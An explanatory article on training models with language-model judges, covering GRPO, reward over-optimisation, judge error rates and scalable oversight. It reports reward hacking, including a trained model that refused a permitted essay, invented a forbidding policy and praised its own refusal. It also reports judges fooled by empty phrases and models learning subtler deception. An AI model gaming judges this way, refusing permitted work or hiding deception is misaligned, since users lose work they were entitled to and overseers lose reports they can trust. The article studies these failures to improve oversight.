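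A developer can check part of this by having the same judge score transcripts from the old and new models on the same day, which removes any effect of an updated judge. To learn whether the new model hides more, people have to label transcripts from both models and compare the judge's miss rates. Some uses of a judge need neither step. OpenAI has judges search past ChatGPT conversations for places where the user's mood worsened, then look for something the model did wrong. The aim is to find conversations worth a closer look, so a judge that misses many of them can still be useful, as long as nobody treats the number it finds as the total.

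## What happens when models are trained against a judge

When a developer trains a model on a judge's scores, the judge's errors affect the model's behaviour as well as the figures reported about it. The model answers a question, the judge scores the answer, and a training algorithm uses that score as the reward, adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This repeats, often for hundreds of thousands of answers.

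One common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model answer each question several times, say eight. It then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. If all eight answers get the same score, the model learns nothing from that question.

### When errors fall evenly

Suppose the judge accepts or rejects each answer, and an accepted answer earns a reward of 1. The positive case is now a good answer, so the false-positive rate is the share of bad answers that the judge accepts. If a share g of the answers is good, and the error rates are the same for every kind of answer, the equation for reported rates becomes

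average reward = FPR + J × g

As long as J is positive, a model gets a higher average reward when more of its answers are good. For example, suppose a developer gives a reward of 1 to every transcript that the running example's judge doesn't flag. The judge accepts 97% of honest transcripts and 20% of deceptive ones, so the average reward is 0.20 + 0.77 × g, where g is the share of transcripts that are honest. A model that goes from 98% honest to fully honest raises its average reward by about 0.015, compared with 0.02 under a perfect judge.

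Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how such errors affect GRPO. The algorithm divides rewards by their standard deviation σ, so a good answer's adjusted score is on average J/σ higher than a bad answer's. For a model that is 98% honest, this gap is 3.7 with the running example's judge and 7.1 with a perfect one, so the push towards honesty is about half as strong. In their mathematical model, bad answers eventually disappear if J is positive and take over if it is negative. Errors that don't change J's sign only affect how long this takes. When they trained a small model to write Python code with deliberately corrupted rewards, the direction of learning also reversed at J = 0.

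Real training runs stop after a limited time, so slower learning can still leave a worse model. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short programming problems, with the share of automatic tests passed as the reward. For a random share of questions, they reversed every test result for all the model's answers. When they did this for 20% of questions, which makes J 0.6, the trained model scored within one point of a model trained on correct results (95% interval from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 better). At 30%, it lost about two points. At 40%, the loss was much larger, although J was still positive.

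This is reassuring about random errors, but those experiments generated new errors each time a question came up. If a judge misgrades the same kind of answer every time, the model can learn from that pattern of errors.

### When errors depend on the answer

Suppose a model can write in a plain or polished style. The substance of its polished answers is less carefully worked out, so fewer of them are good, but the judge readily gives them high scores.

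| | Plain answers | Polished answers |
|---|---|---|
| Share that are good | 70% | 40% |
| Good answers that the judge accepts | 90% | 95% |
| Bad answers that the judge accepts | 10% | 60% |
| J | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Average reward | 0.66 | 0.74 |

The model gets more reward by switching to the polished style, although J is positive for both styles. If 90% of its answers are plain at the start, 67% of its answers are good and the judge is right 87% of the time. Once all its answers are polished, only 40% are good and the judge is right 62% of the time, yet the average reward has risen from 0.67 to 0.74. The judge has not changed, but its accuracy has fallen because training moved the model towards answers that the judge more often gets wrong.

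Quality could recover later if the model can learn to write good polished answers, because these still get a higher reward than bad ones (0.95 against 0.60). But if the judge accepts some kind of bad answer more often than any good answer, further training makes quality worse.

### The rise and fall of true quality

The classic measurements of this problem predate language-model judges. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied reward models, which output a score without written reasoning. Human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced them with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They trained smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked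 both the proxy and gold scores.

The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Researchers call this over-optimisation, an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning (the training loop described above) and by best-of-n, which leaves the model unchanged and keeps whichever of n answers the proxy scores highest. With d for the distance between the new outputs and the original model's (the square root of a standard measure called KL divergence), the gold score followed these curves:

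best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early gain and β how quickly over-optimisation reduces it. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β. The gain is gone at twice that distance, and beyond that the answers are worse than the original model's. With reinforcement learning, the gain is gone at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

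Larger proxies and more training data raised the peak gold score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and found that the peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of that number, though a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. On either curve, each further improvement requires many times more data.

Random error alone can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Among answers with a given proxy score, each extra point of proxy score then brings, on average, this much true quality:

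variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, half of every gain in proxy score is a gain in true quality. That fraction can be small but never negative, so true quality would keep rising. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall in true quality mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data, it may keep rewarding length after that stops helping.

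### Language models as the reward

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the experiment with language-model judges. The gold judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9. The researchers trained Qwen3 models of different sizes to reproduce its scores, some immediately and others after reasoning in writing. They then used these judges to train three other models on general requests.

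When the training judges didn't reason, the result was similar to the one from 2022. The trained models ended up with nearly the maximum score from their training judge, while their scores from the gold judge eventually dropped. A larger training judge delayed the drop but didn't prevent it. When the training judges had learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning, both scores kept rising, which seemed to solve the problem.

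The researchers then read the answers. Asked for an essay about habits that lead to success, a trained Llama 3.1 8B refused, invented a policy forbidding such essays, and added a note praising its own refusal. It used this strategy consistently in more than 100 answers they inspected. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to target the trick, but the judge still missed it. The trick also worked on a judge from outside the experiment. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, the same model scored 89.6%, behind only OpenAI's o3 among the models listed.

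Better judges than these are now available, and they might well spot such a crude trick. But the trick emerged during training without anyone designing it, so blocking it doesn't rule out others. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes another case, in which a model in training collapsed into writing empty opening phrases. Its judge, the much larger Qwen2.5 72B, kept accepting them as correct answers.

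### Does accuracy on a test set predict the result?

In the study by Liu and colleagues, agreement with reference labels, the natural criterion for choosing a training judge, would have been a poor guide. The table gives each judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test set (Krippendorff's alpha) and how the gold judge's scores changed during training.

| Training judge | Agreement | Gold judge's scores of the trained models |
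|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.897 | Fell in the end |
| Qwen3 8B, imitating the gold judge's reasoning | 0.893 | Kept rising |
| Qwen3 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Fell in the end |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning without imitation | 0.860 | Fell in the end |
| Qwen3 4B, imitating the gold judge's reasoning | 0.859 | Kept rising |

Judges with almost the same agreement had opposite effects on the models trained against them, and the judge with the highest agreement was among those that failed. Even when scores kept rising, the answers were not necessarily good, as the invented policies show.

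Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer an explanation. Training can reinforce a trick only if the model sometimes tries it and the judge accepts it. They multiply these two probabilities and call the result, per training step, the trick's "exposure":

exposure = answers per step × share of answers that use the trick × share of those that the judge accepts

If a model generates 256 answers per training step, a trick that appears in 4% of them and fools the judge 60% of the time is rewarded about six times per step. A trick that appears in 0.3% of answers and fools the judge 90% of the time is rewarded less than once per step on average. The model is therefore likely to learn the first trick, even though the second would look like the bigger problem in a test of the judge alone.

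The researchers fine-tuned a small model to produce 14 known tricks at different rates, then trained it on mathematics problems against seven judges. The tricks were worthless answers, such as a lone punctuation mark or a bare claim to be correct. In the 12 main runs where the model exploited a trick, the first one it exploited always had the highest exposure, but had the highest acceptance rate in only six. One judge was 97.9% accurate on the model's ordinary answers, and another was 93.3% accurate. On hard problems, the model exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the other in one, because the more accurate judge accepted far more of the worthless answers.

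The model exploited tricks only on hard problems. An accepted trick there is often the only rewarded answer in its group, so GRPO reinforces it about 2.6 times as strongly as on easy problems. In four repeat runs, the researchers blocked a trick, and the model exploited another one each time. The evidence covers only one small model and known tricks, which the model almost never produced without the fine-tuning. A developer can still use the method before training by sampling the model's answers and checking how often the judge accepts each kind of bad answer.

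Other results suggest that judge quality does matter. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal error on test data were equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained two small models on medical and scientific questions and varied how the judge worked. Having the judge check all the criteria in one call instead of separately made it less accurate in seven of eight settings, and models trained with it did better in only six of 16 comparisons. Asking for the verdict before the critique gave the highest accuracy in five of eight settings and the best trained model in 12 of 16 comparisons.

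But more accurate judgments didn't always produce better models there either. When the judge rated each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of answering true or false, the trained models did better in 10 of 16 comparisons. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, they did better in seven of eight, although the ratings were less accurate than the true/false verdicts in all four settings tested. Zhang and colleagues point out that ratings produce fewer ties, so the model can learn from more groups of answers under GRPO. Many of the differences were small. A language model scored the trained models, so the results don't show which ones people would have preferred.

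A judge can also reach a correct verdict for a bad reason. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared judges' critiques with human ones and report that 20% to 30% of correct choices between two answers came with a flawed critique. With only two options, a judge can often guess right. The reported share may be too high, since a sound critique that differs from the human one could count as flawed. Still, a judge that is right for the wrong reason is likely to fail once training changes the answers, and testing only its verdicts would not reveal this weakness.

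The evidence supports using test accuracy to reject bad judges, but not to choose confidently between good ones. Briefly training a model against each judge and having people read the resulting answers would be a better test.

### Judges weaker than the model they supervise

If models become more capable than the people and judges that supervise them, developers will have to train them with weaker judges. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied weaker judges in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024). A weaker model acted as the judge and chose between two answers to a question. In "debate", two stronger models argued for opposite answers. In "consultancy", one stronger model argued for a single answer, which could be wrong. The judge also answered without help, as a baseline.

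Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every kind of task. Debate clearly improved accuracy over judging without help when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. The improvement over judging without help was mixed in mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge lacked skill rather than information. The debaters were not trained to win, so the study could not show whether they would learn to mislead the judge.

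Training experiments with weaker judges have had mixed results. Plesner and colleagues replaced the programming tests with a judge, Qwen3 4B, that was half the size of the model being trained. The judge read the code and predicted whether it would pass. The trained model's true score rose from 0.49 to a peak of 0.70, then fell to 0.65 while the judge's scores kept rising, so they could not show when to stop training. With a 30B judge, the peak was 0.87, close to the 0.90 reached with real tests. Each result comes from a single run.

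A small judge can also be hard to fool if its task is narrow. In experiments by Lyu and colleagues, the hardest judge to fool, xVerify, had a third as many parameters as the model being trained. xVerify only has to compare an answer with a reference, and the model never exploited it. By contrast, an 8B model learned to fool the much larger gpt-oss-120b. Size alone is therefore a poor measure of whether a judge is strong enough for a given task.

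Gao and colleagues compared trained models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, both much larger than their 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger model did not over-optimise the proxy more than the smaller one did. But they warn that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that their curves may not hold for models that can.

### Why the training judge can't be the only test

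The training judge's scores show how well the model has learned to satisfy that judge. In the two-style example, the judge's average score rises from 0.67 to 0.74 while the share of good answers falls from 67% to 40%. Correcting for the judge's error rates doesn't help if the developer measured them before training. On the original mix of answers, the judge accepted 90.3% of good answers and 19.1% of bad ones. With these rates and the final score of 0.74, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives an estimate of 77% good answers, nearly twice the true share.

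Testing a model on new questions doesn't show whether it has learned to fool the judge if the same judge scores the answers. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) reports that rewards on held-out questions rose along with rewards in training. This is evidence that the model did not merely memorise the training questions, but a trick that fools the judge would work on new questions too. The paper acknowledges that it has no independent check of the judge against people or other judges.

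The danger of training a model against a judge of deception is that the model learns to hide its deception. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that a judge catches 95% of blatant deception and 35% of subtle deception. If a model that deceives in 2% of transcripts switched entirely from blatant to subtle deception, the judge's correct flags would fall from 190 to 70 per 10,000 transcripts. Training would reward the switch, and to the developer it would look like a large improvement in honesty.

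A second judge from a different company, with its own rubric and kept out of training, would catch errors that only the first judge makes. Even that can fail, since answers optimised for a small Qwen judge also fooled gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. Checking the result with code is more reliable where it is possible, as with programming tests. Otherwise people have to read a random sample of the trained model's answers.

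They should do this during training as well as at the end, because the judge's error rates change as the model changes. Wang and colleagues kept retraining one of their reward models for this reason. Gao and colleagues' formula implies, under some simplifying assumptions, that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, each with a freshly trained reward model, adds βd log k to the final gold score. If the developer uses the second judge's scores in any of these rounds, even just to choose which version of the model to keep, they need another independent test for the final version.
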